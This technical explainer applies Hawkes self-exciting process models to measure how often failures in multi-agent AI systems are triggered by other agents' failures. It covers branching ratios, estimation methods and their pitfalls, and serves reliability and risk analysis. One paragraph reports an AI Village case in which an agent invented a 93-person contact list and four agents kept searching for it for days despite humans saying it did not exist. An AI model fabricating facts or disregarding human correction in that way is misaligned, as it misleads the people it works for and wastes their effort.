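# Measuring how much multi-agent AI failure is triggered by other agents' failures

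## What it means for one agent's failure to trigger another's

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, acts through tools and adjusts to the results. Organisations increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Failures in these groups often happen close together. Sometimes an earlier failure causes a later one, but two agents can also make separate mistakes in the same hour, or both stop because of a fault in something they share. Measuring triggered failure means estimating the fraction of all failures that were caused by earlier ones.

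Take an invented company with four agents. The research agent misreads a table and reports 40,000 customers where there are 4,000. The coding agent uses the figure and builds a billing tool for ten times the load it will ever see. Twenty minutes later the provider of the language model behind all four agents has an outage. The scheduling and support agents, which exchange messages with nobody, both stop in the middle of a task, while the other two happen to be idle. Once the model is back, the research agent opens its own notes, finds the 40,000 and repeats it in a second report. The company's log for the afternoon looks like this:

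| Time | Agent | Failure | Severity | Agents in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Research | Reports 40,000 customers instead of 4,000 | Medium | Coding |
| 14:20 | Coding | Builds a billing tool for 40,000 customers | High | Research |
| 14:40 | Scheduling | Drops a booking when the model stops answering | Low | None |
| 14:40 | Support | Abandons a customer's request, same reason | Low | None |
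| 15:10 | Research | Copies 40,000 from its notes into a second report | Medium | Coding |

### Four origins of a failure

The coding agent failed because of another agent's failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer hypothetical chain of this kind. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and three other agents act on the number without questioning it. A procurement agent rushes in materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory for them, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

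One agent's failure has also triggered others' in practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while humans kept telling them it did not exist. Contact between agents does not always spread failure, though. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

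The research agent's second report has a different origin, **the same agent's earlier failure**. Agents that work on long tasks are prone to this because an early error in a plan carries into every later step. It should have its own category because the research agent would still copy from its own notes even if the company cut every link between its agents.

The scheduling and support agents failed from a **common cause**, a single condition that makes several agents fail without any of them triggering another's failure. On 23 November 2026, many Claude models returned more errors than usual at the same time. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an outage tracker's log, dates the problems to between 09:50 and 11:08 UTC and lists Anthropic's programming interface and its coding agent among the affected services. Agents at unrelated companies could have failed together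 in those 78 minutes without communicating with each other.

A common cause can also go unnoticed for months. If five fraud-detection agents are variants of one base model, a scheme that exploits the model's blind spot gets past all five, and their agreement looks like confirmation that the transactions are legitimate. Using different models helps less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

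The remaining failure, the misread table, was an **unprompted mistake**. Nothing had gone wrong before it and no outside condition had changed. Language models choose their words partly by random sampling, so the same agent can get a task right one day and wrong the next. Their abilities are also surprisingly uneven, so an agent that summarises market trends well may not read a simple chart reliably.

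These origins can be hard to tell apart in a single case. When a panel of agents votes for a wrong answer, the agents may have influenced each other, or they may share a model that gets the question wrong. A shared model can also increase triggering, because agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots and so are worse at catching each other's errors.

### Where the question came from, and what "background" hides

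Seismologists faced this problem long before anyone ran AI agents. Slow movement of the Earth's crust produces earthquakes at a roughly steady rate in any one region, and each of these can trigger aftershocks, which can trigger more. Shcherbakov and Kothari (2025), in *Earthquake Declustering Using Supervised Machine Learning*, explain that seismologists want to separate the two groups because the hazard maps used by engineers and insurers depend on the steady rate, which aftershocks obscure. They also say that it is very difficult to determine what caused a given earthquake. Console, Jackson and Kagan (2010), in *Using the ETAS model for catalog declustering and seismic background assessment*, therefore give each earthquake a probability of being triggered instead of a yes-or-no label. A similar question arises in financial markets. In the ideal version of the efficient market hypothesis,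 prices move only in response to news, but several studies had managed to explain only a small fraction of price movements that way. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, asked what proportion of price changes came from earlier price changes. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The standard aftershock model belongs to the same family.

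Models of this family classify each event as either triggered or background. A background event is a failure that no earlier recorded failure triggered. The outage and the misread table both count as background, and so does an outside shock that reaches only one agent, such as a corrupted document.

A background failure is one that no earlier failure triggered, but it can still come from inside the system, as the research agent's mistake did. Filimonov and Sornette treat the background in their market data as the effect of outside news, and call the rest "endogenous", meaning generated from within. That makes some sense in a market, where news is the obvious candidate for a price change that no earlier one triggered, but it is wrong for AI agents. If 40% of failures are triggered, the outside world did not necessarily cause the other 60%. The agents could just be unreliable, even if nothing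 outside went wrong.

### What goes into the record

A *failure event* is one recorded failure of one agent. The record includes the time and, where known, the severity and which other agents the failing agent was in contact with. A *triggered event* is a failure that would not have happened then without an earlier failure. The *triggered share* is the fraction of all failure events that are triggered. The *cross-agent share* is the fraction of all failure events directly triggered by another agent's failure, rather than by an earlier failure of the same agent. In the invented log, two of the five events are triggered, the billing tool's failure and the second report, so the triggered share is 40%. Only the billing tool's failure was directly triggered by another agent's failure, so the cross-agent share is 20%.

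A failure counts as triggered only if it would not have happened without the other agent's failure, so finding a message in the log is not enough. Suppose the coding agent had also read the customer table and would have misread it in the same way, because it runs on the same model. Its failure would then have happened at 14:20 with or without the research agent. It therefore counts as a background event with a common cause, even though the log shows the false figure passing from one agent to the other.

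The answer also depends heavily on what the company counts as a failure, even when the agents' behavior is the same. If the company logs only high-severity failures, the billing tool's failure is the only event in the record. The error that caused it is missing, so it counts as background, and the triggered share drops from 40% to zero. If the company instead logs every failed request, the record might also include twenty retries that the scheduling agent made during the outage. Each retry happened only because the previous attempt had failed, so all twenty are triggered events. The record then holds 25 events, with a triggered share of 88% and a cross-agent share of 4%.

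Sometimes it is unclear whether the first agent failed at all. In another hypothetical from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid tells a communications agent that a substation is "stable". To an engineer, this means the substation is out of immediate danger. The communications agent takes it to mean fixed and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. The public announcement is a triggered failure if the first message counts as a failure, and an unprompted mistake otherwise. In harder cases, many individually reasonable actions add up to harm and no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and more logging does not resolve it.

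More logging helps with the ordinary cases. They recommend recording each agent's actions, the messages it passes on, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context, with identifiers that distinguish running copies of the same agent. The contact list in the AI Village shows why recording messages alone is not enough. Much of the belief in the list spread through the empty file, so a chat log would have missed an important link and made some triggered failures look spontaneous.

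Many records contain little more than the times of failures. An analyst can still look for clustering in those times, but *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) points out that a burst can come from stronger triggering or from a temporary rise in outside events, and that the overall event rate isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### What the number is for

If other agents trigger most of a company's agent failures, the obvious place to make fixes is the links between agents. The company can require fixed formats for handing work over, check what one agent passes to the next, or save earlier states so that it can roll back a bad run. The cross-agent share is the number to use for this decision, because a high triggered share is little evidence about the links if it consists of retries and errors that agents copied from themselves.

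If most failures are background events, rewiring the links between agents will not achieve much, and the choice is between better agents and less shared dependence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows the difference in a mathematical model, where splitting a fleet of agents into separate segments can keep a contagion from spreading widely. Adding more agents that run on the same underlying AI model does not protect against a shock to that AI model, because every added agent is exposed to it too. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so the result helps match remedies to problems but does not show how common each problem is.

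The triggered share cannot show whether to improve the agents or reduce their shared dependence, because the background includes failures from both problems. Choosing between them requires splitting the background further. Separating triggered failures from the background can also go wrong. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an unobserved common factor and real triggering look alike in aggregate data. A company that mistook a provider's outages for triggering could spend a year redesigning the handoffs between its agents and remain just as dependent on that provider.

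Even when most recorded failures were triggered, changing links may not be the best remedy, because every chain of failures starts with a background event. In the manufacturer's case, three of the four failures were triggered, but a forecasting agent that could read bar charts would have prevented all four. Reid and colleagues point out that making individual agents more reliable also reduces propagating failures. A high triggered share therefore raises the value of both remedies, since cutting a link stops the failures downstream of it and preventing the initial mistake stops the whole chain. The better choice depends on the resources each requires.

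The last reason to want an estimate is to know how far a small problem could spread. The *branching ratio* is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. At a ratio of 0.5, a background failure leads on average to one further failure, counting everything down the chain. At 0.9, it leads to nine. At 1, each failure on average replaces itself, and above 1, a single failure can set off a chain that keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. Filimonov and Sornette compare the distance from a ratio of 1 to the safety margin of a nuclear plant. This distance is hard to judge by eye because even at 0.9, many chains end after a failure or two and a few run very long. A quiet month is therefore weak evidence that the ratio is low.

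## The self-exciting model and the share it implies

In a Hawkes process, the branching ratio, an average number of failures, equals the share of failures that were triggered, so analysts who want the share usually estimate the ratio. This equality depends on conditions that a team of AI agents can easily break.

*Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (Hawkes, 1971) proposed the process and suggested applying it to epidemics, neurons and complex equipment such as computers. A few years earlier, Lewis, at IBM, had built a forerunner of the model to describe patterns of computer failures.

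### The intensity

The model is a formula for the intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of time given everything that has happened so far:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over every failure i with tᵢ < t

Here λ(t) is the intensity at time t, and μ is the background rate, the rate at which failures would occur if none triggered another. The i-th failure occurs at time tᵢ, and the kernel φ gives the amount φ(t − tᵢ) that this failure still adds to the intensity at time t. The kernel is never negative, and the contributions of different failures add up.

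The most common kernel is exponential, φ(s) = αe^(−βs), where s is the time since the failure, α is how much the rate jumps and β is how fast the jump fades. Suppose a fleet of agents has a background rate of 0.25 failures an hour, or six a day, with α = 0.5 and β = 1 per hour. A failure at noon lifts the rate from 0.25 to 0.75. By one o'clock the extra 0.5 has faded to 0.18, so the rate is 0.43. A second failure then would lift it to 0.93.

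The area under the kernel is the branching ratio n. For the exponential kernel this is α/β, which is 0.5 in the example. For a given area, the kernel's shape affects only when the triggered failures occur, not how many there are. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more, so seismologists use a kernel with a much longer tail. The kernel would also need a long tail to model an agent that rereads a faulty note weeks after writing it.

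### Family trees

In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes showed, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, that the same process can be built from family trees of failures. Each tree starts with a background failure, and these arrive at random, independently of one another, at the steady rate μ. Every failure, whether background or triggered, directly triggers a random number of others, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, at delays that follow the shape of the kernel. At n = 0.5, about 61% of failures trigger no others.

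In this picture, every triggered failure has exactly one parent, and the trees do not affect one another. If one failure were removed from history, all its descendants would disappear and everything else would happen as before. The triggered failures here therefore meet the definition of a triggered event.

An ordinary record shows when failures happened, but not which failures triggered others. Given the model, we can use the intensity to calculate the probability that a failure was triggered. If the second failure in the example comes at one o'clock, the background accounts for 0.25 of the 0.43 failures an hour at that moment. The failure is therefore a background event with probability 58%, and a child of the noon failure with probability 42%. Seismologists use the same ratio of background rate to total rate to calculate the probability that an earthquake is a background event.

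### Why the triggered share equals n

Take a single background failure. It has n children on average, each child has n children of its own, and the generations add up to

n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n)

descendants. With the original failure included, the average family has 1/(1 − n) members. Dividing the descendants by the whole family gives n. Filimonov and Sornette point out that the families are independent and all follow the same rule, so the ratio holds for the record as a whole. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, express it as a probability: a failure picked at random was triggered with probability n.

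A simple count gives the same result more quickly. Suppose a record holds 1,000 failures and n is 0.5. Each failure has half a child on average, so there are about 500 children. If each child has only one parent, none is counted twice, and about 500 of the 1,000 failures were triggered. The result is fragile because it depends on that assumption. The average failure rate Λ is the background rate μ plus the rate of children from all failures, so Λ = μ + nΛ, which gives Λ = μ/(1 − n). With n at 0.5, a background rate of six failures a day therefore gives an average of twelve a day.

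Filimonov and Sornette state the equality for n below 1 and a constant background. The first condition is needed because the series otherwise has no finite sum. The second matters most in short records, where many children have yet to occur. Over a long enough record, the count of parents and children works no matter when the background failures arrive. If the company in the example launches its fleet with no earlier failures, the first failure must be a background event. Two hours after launch, the expected rate is 0.41 an hour and still rising toward 0.5, and only 39% of the failures at that point are triggered. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) likewise reads n as a share only in the stationary case, where the process has settled into a steady average.

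A changing background rate also distorts the estimate of n itself, usually upwards, as *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found in Japanese futures trading.

### Below, at and above 1

When n is below 1, every family eventually dies out and the average rate is steady, though failures can still be spread very unevenly over time. Laub, Taimre and Pollett give Hawkes's result that the number of failures over a long period of length t has a variance close to μt/(1 − n)³. With six background failures a day and n = 0.5, a 30-day month has 360 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 38, twice that of independent failures at the same overall rate. At n = 0.9, the average is 1,800 and the standard deviation is about 424, ten times the independent figure.

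At exactly 1, the critical point, every family still dies out, but the average family is infinitely large because a few families are enormous. With any steady background rate, the expected rate then climbs forever. If α in the earlier example rose from 0.5 to 1, the expected rate a day after launch would be 25 times the background rate. Filimonov and Sornette list n = 1 among the stationary cases, but *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) shows that a stationary process with a finite average rate can have n = 1 only if the background rate is zero. Agents that make unprompted mistakes have a background rate above zero, so they do not meet that condition.

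When n is above 1, a family of failures may never end, though most still do if n is only a little above 1. At n = 1.2, about 69% of background failures start families that die out on their own. But background failures keep arriving, and eventually one starts a family that doesn't die out, after which the number of failures grows exponentially. *A branching construction for nonlinear Hawkes processes* (Costa and Ligonnière, 2026) proves under weak conditions that the number of events in any finite period stays finite, even when n is above 1, so Hardiman and colleagues' claim that the intensity explodes in finite time is too strong.

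When the ratio is above 1, it also no longer equals the share of failures that were triggered, since a share can't exceed 100%. The triggered share instead approaches 100% as the cascade grows. A ratio above 1 can't last in a real fleet, because the fleet would run out of tasks or somebody would switch it off.

### Several groups of agents

A single n says nothing about which agents trigger which. For that, each group of agents needs its own background rate, and each pair of groups needs its own kernel:

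λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σⱼ Σᵢ φₖⱼ(t − tⱼᵢ)

The intensity of failures in group k is λₖ, and tⱼᵢ is the time of the i-th failure in group j. The kernel φₖⱼ is the effect of a failure in group j on the rate in group k. The area under it, Gₖⱼ, is the average number of failures in k that one failure in j directly triggers. These areas form the branching matrix G. (Some papers, including one by Laub, Lee and colleagues, swap the rows and columns.) The family trees work as before, except that each failure now has a type as well as a time.

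The rate equation becomes Λ = μ + GΛ, where Λ and μ are now lists of rates, one for each group. Hawkes solved it as Λ = (I − G)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose group 1 has 6 background failures a day and group 2 has 2, and

G = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]]

The first column describes a failure in group 1, which directly triggers 0.2 failures in its own group and 0.4 in group 2. A failure in group 2 triggers 0.3 in group 1 and 0.1 in its own group. The average rates therefore satisfy

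Λ₁ = 6 + 0.2Λ₁ + 0.3Λ₂

Λ₂ = 2 + 0.4Λ₁ + 0.1Λ₂

and the solution is Λ₁ = 10 and Λ₂ = 6.67 failures a day. Multiplying these rates by the entries of G shows where the failures come from:

| Failures per day | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 6 | 2 | 8 | 48% |
| Directly triggered by the same group | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 16% |
| Directly triggered by the other group | 2 | 4 | 6 | 36% |
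| Total | 10 | 6.67 | 16.67 | 100% |

The triggered share is 52% overall, 40% in group 1 and 70% in group 2. Triggering between groups accounts for 36% of all failures, and triggering within groups accounts for 16%. The cross-agent share is therefore 36% only if each group is a single agent. If a group contains several agents, some of the 16% also passed from one agent to another, and the cross-agent share is between 36% and 52%.

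The inverse matrix can also link failures to the background failures that started them. *Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2011) derives the average number of descendants of each type, over all generations. In the example, a background failure in group 1 produces a family of 2.17 failures on average, counting itself, and one in group 2 produces a family of 1.83. The six daily background failures in group 1 therefore account for 13 of the 16.67 daily failures, even though group 2 has the higher triggered share.

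The system is **stable** when the spectral radius of G, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Here the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.2, so the spectral radius is 0.5. The spectral radius also determines how fast successive generations of failures shrink, so each generation here is soon about half the size of the one before. The 8 background failures a day lead directly to 4.4 more, those lead to 2.12, and those to 1.08.

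The triggered share is the average number of children per failure across the failures that actually occur. It differs from the spectral radius, although the two are close here, at 0.52 and 0.50. A failure in group 1 has 0.6 children and one in group 2 has 0.4. Since 60% of failures are in group 1, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In later generations the failures split evenly between the groups, so their average is 0.5. If all 8 background failures happened in group 1, the share would rise to 54%, and if they all happened in group 2, it would fall to 45%, but the spectral radius would be 0.5 in both cases.

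The triggered share and the spectral radius can be much further apart. Suppose ten agents work in a line, each handing its work to the next. Only the first makes mistakes of its own, and each failure triggers on average one failure in the next agent. Nine in ten failures are then triggered, but the spectral radius is zero because failures never travel back up the line and every chain must stop by the tenth agent. This arrangement is realistic for agents, and its 90% share does not mean it is close to a runaway cascade.

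One dangerous group does not by itself make the whole system unstable. Suppose each failure of an orchestrating agent, which assigns work to the others, triggers an average of 0.2 further orchestrator failures and 1.0 worker failures, while each worker failure triggers 0.1 in each group. An orchestrator failure then has 1.2 children on average, but the spectral radius is 0.47. Nagaraj and Lee use a limit of this kind for their fleets of AI agents. Measuring the entries of G in a real fleet is hard partly because the matrix grows with the square of the number of agents. Fifty agents have 2,500 branching ratios, so in practice an analyst has to group the agents.

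### What the linear model cannot express

Everything so far relies on adding up contributions that are never negative. Agents do not always affect each other that way.

The first difficulty is **correction**. If a reviewing agent catches half of the errors passed to it, the model can represent this with a smaller entry in G. But a failure can also make later failures rarer than if it had never happened, for example by prompting every agent to check its sources for the rest of the day. Representing this effect requires a negative kernel. Hawkes ruled out negative kernels to keep the intensity from falling below zero, though he allowed that a model with a small chance of negative intensity might be a useful approximation. Chen, Shojaie and colleagues (2017), in *The Multivariate Hawkes Process in High Dimensions*, explain that family trees cannot represent the effect because independent families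 cannot suppress one another, so adding a family can only add events.

Some failures need two parent failures. Suppose a bad software release requires both a coding error and a missed review, and both happen on four occasions. The record then contains four coding errors, four missed reviews and four bad releases. Four of these twelve failures were triggered, a share of 33%. Each of the eight earlier failures helped to trigger a release, so the average number of failures that one failure helps to trigger is 8/12, or 0.67. This average is twice the share because each release counts once for each parent.

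**Thresholds** cause a similar problem. When five agents decide an answer by majority vote, the first two wrong votes don't change the result, but the third does. In the linear model, every wrong vote would add the same amount to the risk. The linear intensity also has no upper limit, whereas an agent that handles twenty tasks a day cannot fail at more than twenty. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of the linear model for neurons, which cannot fire at unlimited rates.

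Nonlinear Hawkes processes can represent suppression, thresholds and ceilings. They first add up the influences of past events, some of which may now be negative, and then pass the total through a function ψ:

λ(t) = ψ(Σ h(t − tᵢ))

The kernel h can be positive or negative. Choosing ψ(x) = max(0, μ + x) lets past failures lower the rate, but not below zero. A steep step in ψ produces a threshold, and a flat top caps the rate. If the kernels are never negative, ψ(x) = μ + x gives the linear model.

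Stability no longer depends on n in the same way. The process is guaranteed to be stable if the area under the absolute value of h, multiplied by the steepest slope of ψ, is below 1, a standard condition that *Limit theorems for Hawkes processes including inhibition* (2021) credits to Brémaud and Massoulié. This condition is often much stricter than necessary, because it counts influences that prevent failures against stability just as much as those that cause them. *Stability of discrete-time Hawkes process with inhibition* (2024) finds a wide range of settings in which the process is stable even though solutions of the matching linear equation grow exponentially.

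Costa and Ligonnière study an extreme case that resembles an emergency stop, in which no other event can occur for a fixed period after each event. If the stop is immediate, the number of events grows only in proportion to time, however strong the triggering. With a background of 0.25 failures an hour and a one-hour stop after each failure, the long-run average is between 4.8 and 24 failures a day, even for a kernel whose area is far above 1. If the stop begins after a delay, failures that occur during the delay can keep the cascade going, and exponential growth is possible again.

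In the same example, suppose no failure triggers any other, but the company still stops the fleet for an hour after each one. The average rate falls from 6 to 4.8 failures a day. In the linear model, the triggered share is the total rate minus the background rate, divided by the total, so it comes out as (4.8 − 6)/4.8 = −25% when the true share is zero.

In the linear model, each part of the intensity comes from either the background or one earlier failure, so each new failure can be assigned a parent or to the background. Applying ψ to the total removes this division, so parents can't be assigned the same way in the nonlinear model. Costa and Ligonnière still recover family trees for many nonlinear processes. They start with a linear process that produces at least as many events, then prune branches from its trees with probabilities that depend on the past. The surviving events form the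 nonlinear process. An earlier method started with the same linear process but could remove a parent and keep its child.

Even the pruned trees are not unique, because more than one linear process can serve as the starting point. Suppose earlier surviving failures contribute 0.5 an hour to the rate of the starting process just before a new failure. The new failure is then a background event with probability one third if the background rate is 0.25 an hour, and one half if it is 0.5. Both versions produce failure times with the same statistics, so we could not tell which share is right from failure times alone, however many we had.

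One response is to use an index instead. *Effective measure of endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration point processes* (Filimonov, Wheatley and Sornette, 2013) defines one for a model in which the expected wait until the next event depends on earlier waits. The index is needed because this model does not link each event to an earlier one that triggered it. It runs from 0 to 1, matches n at both ends and, in the paper's simulations, rises with n in between. It can rank systems by how strongly their past activity drives new events, but a value of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the events were triggered.

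The linear share is easiest to defend when failures are sparse, n is low and the effects of each failure fade well before the next background failure. Failures are then unlikely to have two parents or depend on a threshold, and there are few background failures for suppression to prevent. When dozens of failures overlap in a busy fleet, the calculated share may not correspond to any actual count of failures.

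## Estimating the share from a list of failure times

The formulas so far start from a known background rate and kernel. A company with a log has to work backwards, from the times of its failures to the rates that produced them. Four methods do this, and they differ in how much they assume and how much they return:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Failure times and a formula for the kernel | Background rate, kernel and n |
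| Expectation-maximisation | The same, or failure times alone | The same, plus the probability of every possible parent |
| Mean-variance | Counts of failures in equal windows | n only |
| Autocovariance | Counts of failures in short intervals | The shape of the kernel, and n |

### Maximum likelihood

The standard method looks for the background rate and kernel that make the observed log most probable. For N failures at times t₁ to t_N, in a log that runs from 0 to T, the log-likelihood is

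log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

The first term is large when the intensity was high at the times failures occurred. The second is the number of failures the model predicts for the whole log, so a high intensity during periods with few failures lowers the score.

With the exponential kernel φ(s) = αe^(−βs), both terms are easy to compute:

λ(tᵢ) = μ + αAᵢ, where A₁ = 0 and Aᵢ = e^(−β(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))(1 + Aᵢ₋₁)

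∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt = μT + (α/β) Σ (1 − e^(−β(T − tᵢ)))

Aᵢ combines the faded effects of all earlier failures, so the computer does not have to revisit every pair of failures, and the work grows with N instead of N². No formula gives the best μ, α and β, so a program searches for them. The estimate of n is then α/β.

Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, warns that the log-likelihood can be almost flat over large regions, which makes the search very slow or stops it from settling at all. The log-likelihood can also have several peaks. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, fitted sums of exponentials to stock-price changes and in one case found two peaks with different time scales, whose log-likelihoods differed by 63. Once the decay rates are fixed, however, the log-likelihood has no false peaks in the other parameters.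 Lee therefore searches over the decay rates alone, fits the other parameters at each step, and repeats the search from 18 starting points when the kernel has four exponentials.

In *Parametric estimation of Hawkes processes based on ordinary least squares*, Poignard and Potiron (2026) divide time into short steps and regress the number of events in each step on weighted counts of earlier events, where older events get less weight. There is one weighted count for each exponential in the kernel. The method gives standard errors and a test for whether a given exponential is needed. On stock-market trades, it predicted the number of transactions slightly better than maximum likelihood did. Its drawback is that the analyst must set the decay rates beforehand.

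### A probability for every possible parent

If the log recorded each failure's parent, the background rate would simply be the number of background failures divided by T, and n would be the number of children divided by the number of failures. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) describes the family tree as missing data. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses probabilities in place of the unknown parents. Veen and Schoenberg applied it to earthquake models in 2008.

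EM starts from a guess at μ and φ. In its first step, it divides the intensity at each failure among the possible sources, as before:

P(failure i is background) = μ/λ(tᵢ)

P(failure j is the parent of failure i) = φ(tᵢ − tⱼ)/λ(tᵢ)

Suppose the guess is a background rate of 0.1 failures an hour, n = 0.5 and a decay rate of 1 an hour, so that φ(s) = 0.5e^(−s). The log has failures at hours 0, 1, 1.5 and 10. At hour 1.5, the background contributes 0.10 to the intensity, the failure at hour 0 contributes 0.11 and the failure at hour 1 contributes 0.30. Dividing each by their total, 0.51, gives the third row of this table:

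| Failure at hour | Background | Parent at hour 0 | Parent at hour 1 | Parent at hour 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.59 | – |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The background probabilities add up to 2.54. The other 1.46 of the four failures are triggered, so the estimated triggered share is about 36%.

The second step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and updates the guess. If the log ends at hour 24, the new background rate is 2.54/24 = 0.106 an hour and the new n is 1.46/4 = 0.36. EM then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. With the decay rate held at 1, the share drops from 36% to 32% in the next round and settles at 28%. If the log ends at hour 12, the share settles at zero, because the extra twelve quiet hours make three failures in ninety minutes look more like a cluster. Four failures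 are far too few for an estimate, and the 36% mostly reflects the initial guess.

Aftershock researchers usually prefer EM to a direct search. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for earthquake forecasting, explains that they do so because EM is more stable, avoids a difficult integral over the map and separates background from triggered earthquakes as part of the fitting.

**Stochastic declustering** uses the same probabilities to split a record into background and triggered events. Zhuang, Ogata and Vere-Jones introduced it in 2002 for earthquakes whose background rate varies from place to place. As Reinhart describes it, they alternated between fitting the kernel and updating the background map, weighting each earthquake by its background probability. To build a family tree, the method uses these probabilities to pick one parent for each event at random, so different runs can give different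 trees.

In the four-failure example, 52% of such trees have two triggered failures (a share of 50%), 41% have one (25%) and 7% have none (0%). The share would be this uncertain even if the guessed parameters were right. Assigning each failure to its most likely origin would hide this uncertainty and give a share of 50%, well above the average of 36% across the trees.

In 2008 Marsan and Lengliné estimated the kernel without assuming a formula for it. They divided the possible delays into intervals and estimated the kernel's height in each one. This can reveal unexpected delays, such as when a nightly job rereads the day's notes and sets off a burst of failures, but it needs many more events than fitting a formula.

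Researchers can also use the trees to test the model. Zhuang and colleagues later declustered 19,139 Japanese earthquakes to check, among other things, whether aftershocks trigger further aftershocks in the same way as background earthquakes do. Some of the model's assumptions failed, which led to a revised model. A similar check would be useful for agents, because an agent that copies a false figure may pass it on more convincingly than the agent that first misread it.

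### A shortcut from counts

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate n without choosing a kernel. They divide the record into windows of length W, count the events in each, and compute

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If a window is much longer than a typical family lasts, almost every family falls inside a single window. The number of failures in a window then has the mean and variance given earlier for a long period, μW/(1 − n) and about μW/(1 − n)³, so the mean divided by the variance is about (1 − n)². For independent failures the mean and variance are equal, which gives n = 0. The fleet described earlier, with 360 failures in an average month and a standard deviation of 38, has a ratio of 360/38² ≈ 0.25. Taking the square root gives 1 − n ≈ 0.5, so n ≈ 0.5, which is the correct value for that fleet.

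Short windows split families of failures across windows, so the estimate misses part of the clustering. In that fleet, where the effect of a failure fades at a rate of 1 per hour, hourly counts would give an n of about 0.22 and daily counts about 0.48. But longer windows leave fewer counts for estimating the variance. With only a few windows, the estimate of n is often erratic, and it is negative whenever the measured variance is smaller than the mean.

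When the effects of a failure fade very slowly, no fixed window is long enough. Herrera-Marín (*Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, 2026) works out how fast the window should grow as the record gets longer. In simulations with a true n of 0.8, a fixed short window left an average error of 0.28 however long the record was. With growing windows, the error fell from 0.063 to 0.016 as the record became a hundred times longer.

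The formula also attributes all excess variance to triggering, including variance from a changing background. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Seismicity Criticality*, call the formula fragile for this reason. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies it to monthly bankruptcy counts, but first adjusts the counts because the economic cycle could distort the result. Agents' activity also follows cycles, such as office hours and the end of the quarter.

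### Recovering the kernel from the autocovariance

Counting by window discards the timing within each window. The autocovariance ν(τ) keeps it, by measuring how much more often than chance two failures occur a time τ apart. Hardiman and colleagues use a known relation between this quantity and the kernel:

ν̂(ω) = Λ/|1 − φ̂(ω)|²

The hats mark Fourier transforms, which describe a function by its strength at each frequency ω, and Λ is the average failure rate. The analyst measures the autocovariance at many delays, transforms it, divides Λ by the result and takes the square root. This gives the size of 1 − φ̂(ω) but not its phase, and rebuilding the kernel requires both. If n is below 1, the analyst can determine the phase because a failure cannot affect anything before it happens, which makes the kernel zero at negative times.

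At frequency zero, φ̂ is the area under the kernel, which is n. The relation then gives a total autocovariance of Λ/(1 − n)², from which Hardiman and Bouchaud derived their shortcut.

The autocovariance lasts longer than the kernel because it includes grandchildren, later descendants and pairs of failures with the same parent, as well as the direct effect of a failure. In the example fleet, the direct effect falls by 63% every hour, while the autocovariance takes two hours to fall that far. A company that used the autocovariance as its estimate of the delay between a failure and its cause would look too far back in its logs for the cause.

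### Checking the fit

All four methods return an estimate even when the Hawkes model is wrong, so analysts usually check the model with a residual test. They integrate the fitted intensity over each gap between failures. If the model is right, the resulting values are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

With the guessed parameters in the four-failure example, the gaps of 1, 0.5 and 8.5 hours become 0.42, 0.32 and 1.76. The rescaling stretches the burst relative to the quiet period because the model predicts more failures soon after a failure. With a longer log, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the rescaled gaps with the exponential distribution, and a separate test can check whether they are correlated. The standard critical values are too lenient when the parameters were estimated from the same log. Lee corrects for this by simulating logs from the fitted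 model, refitting the model to each and measuring how large the mismatch usually is.

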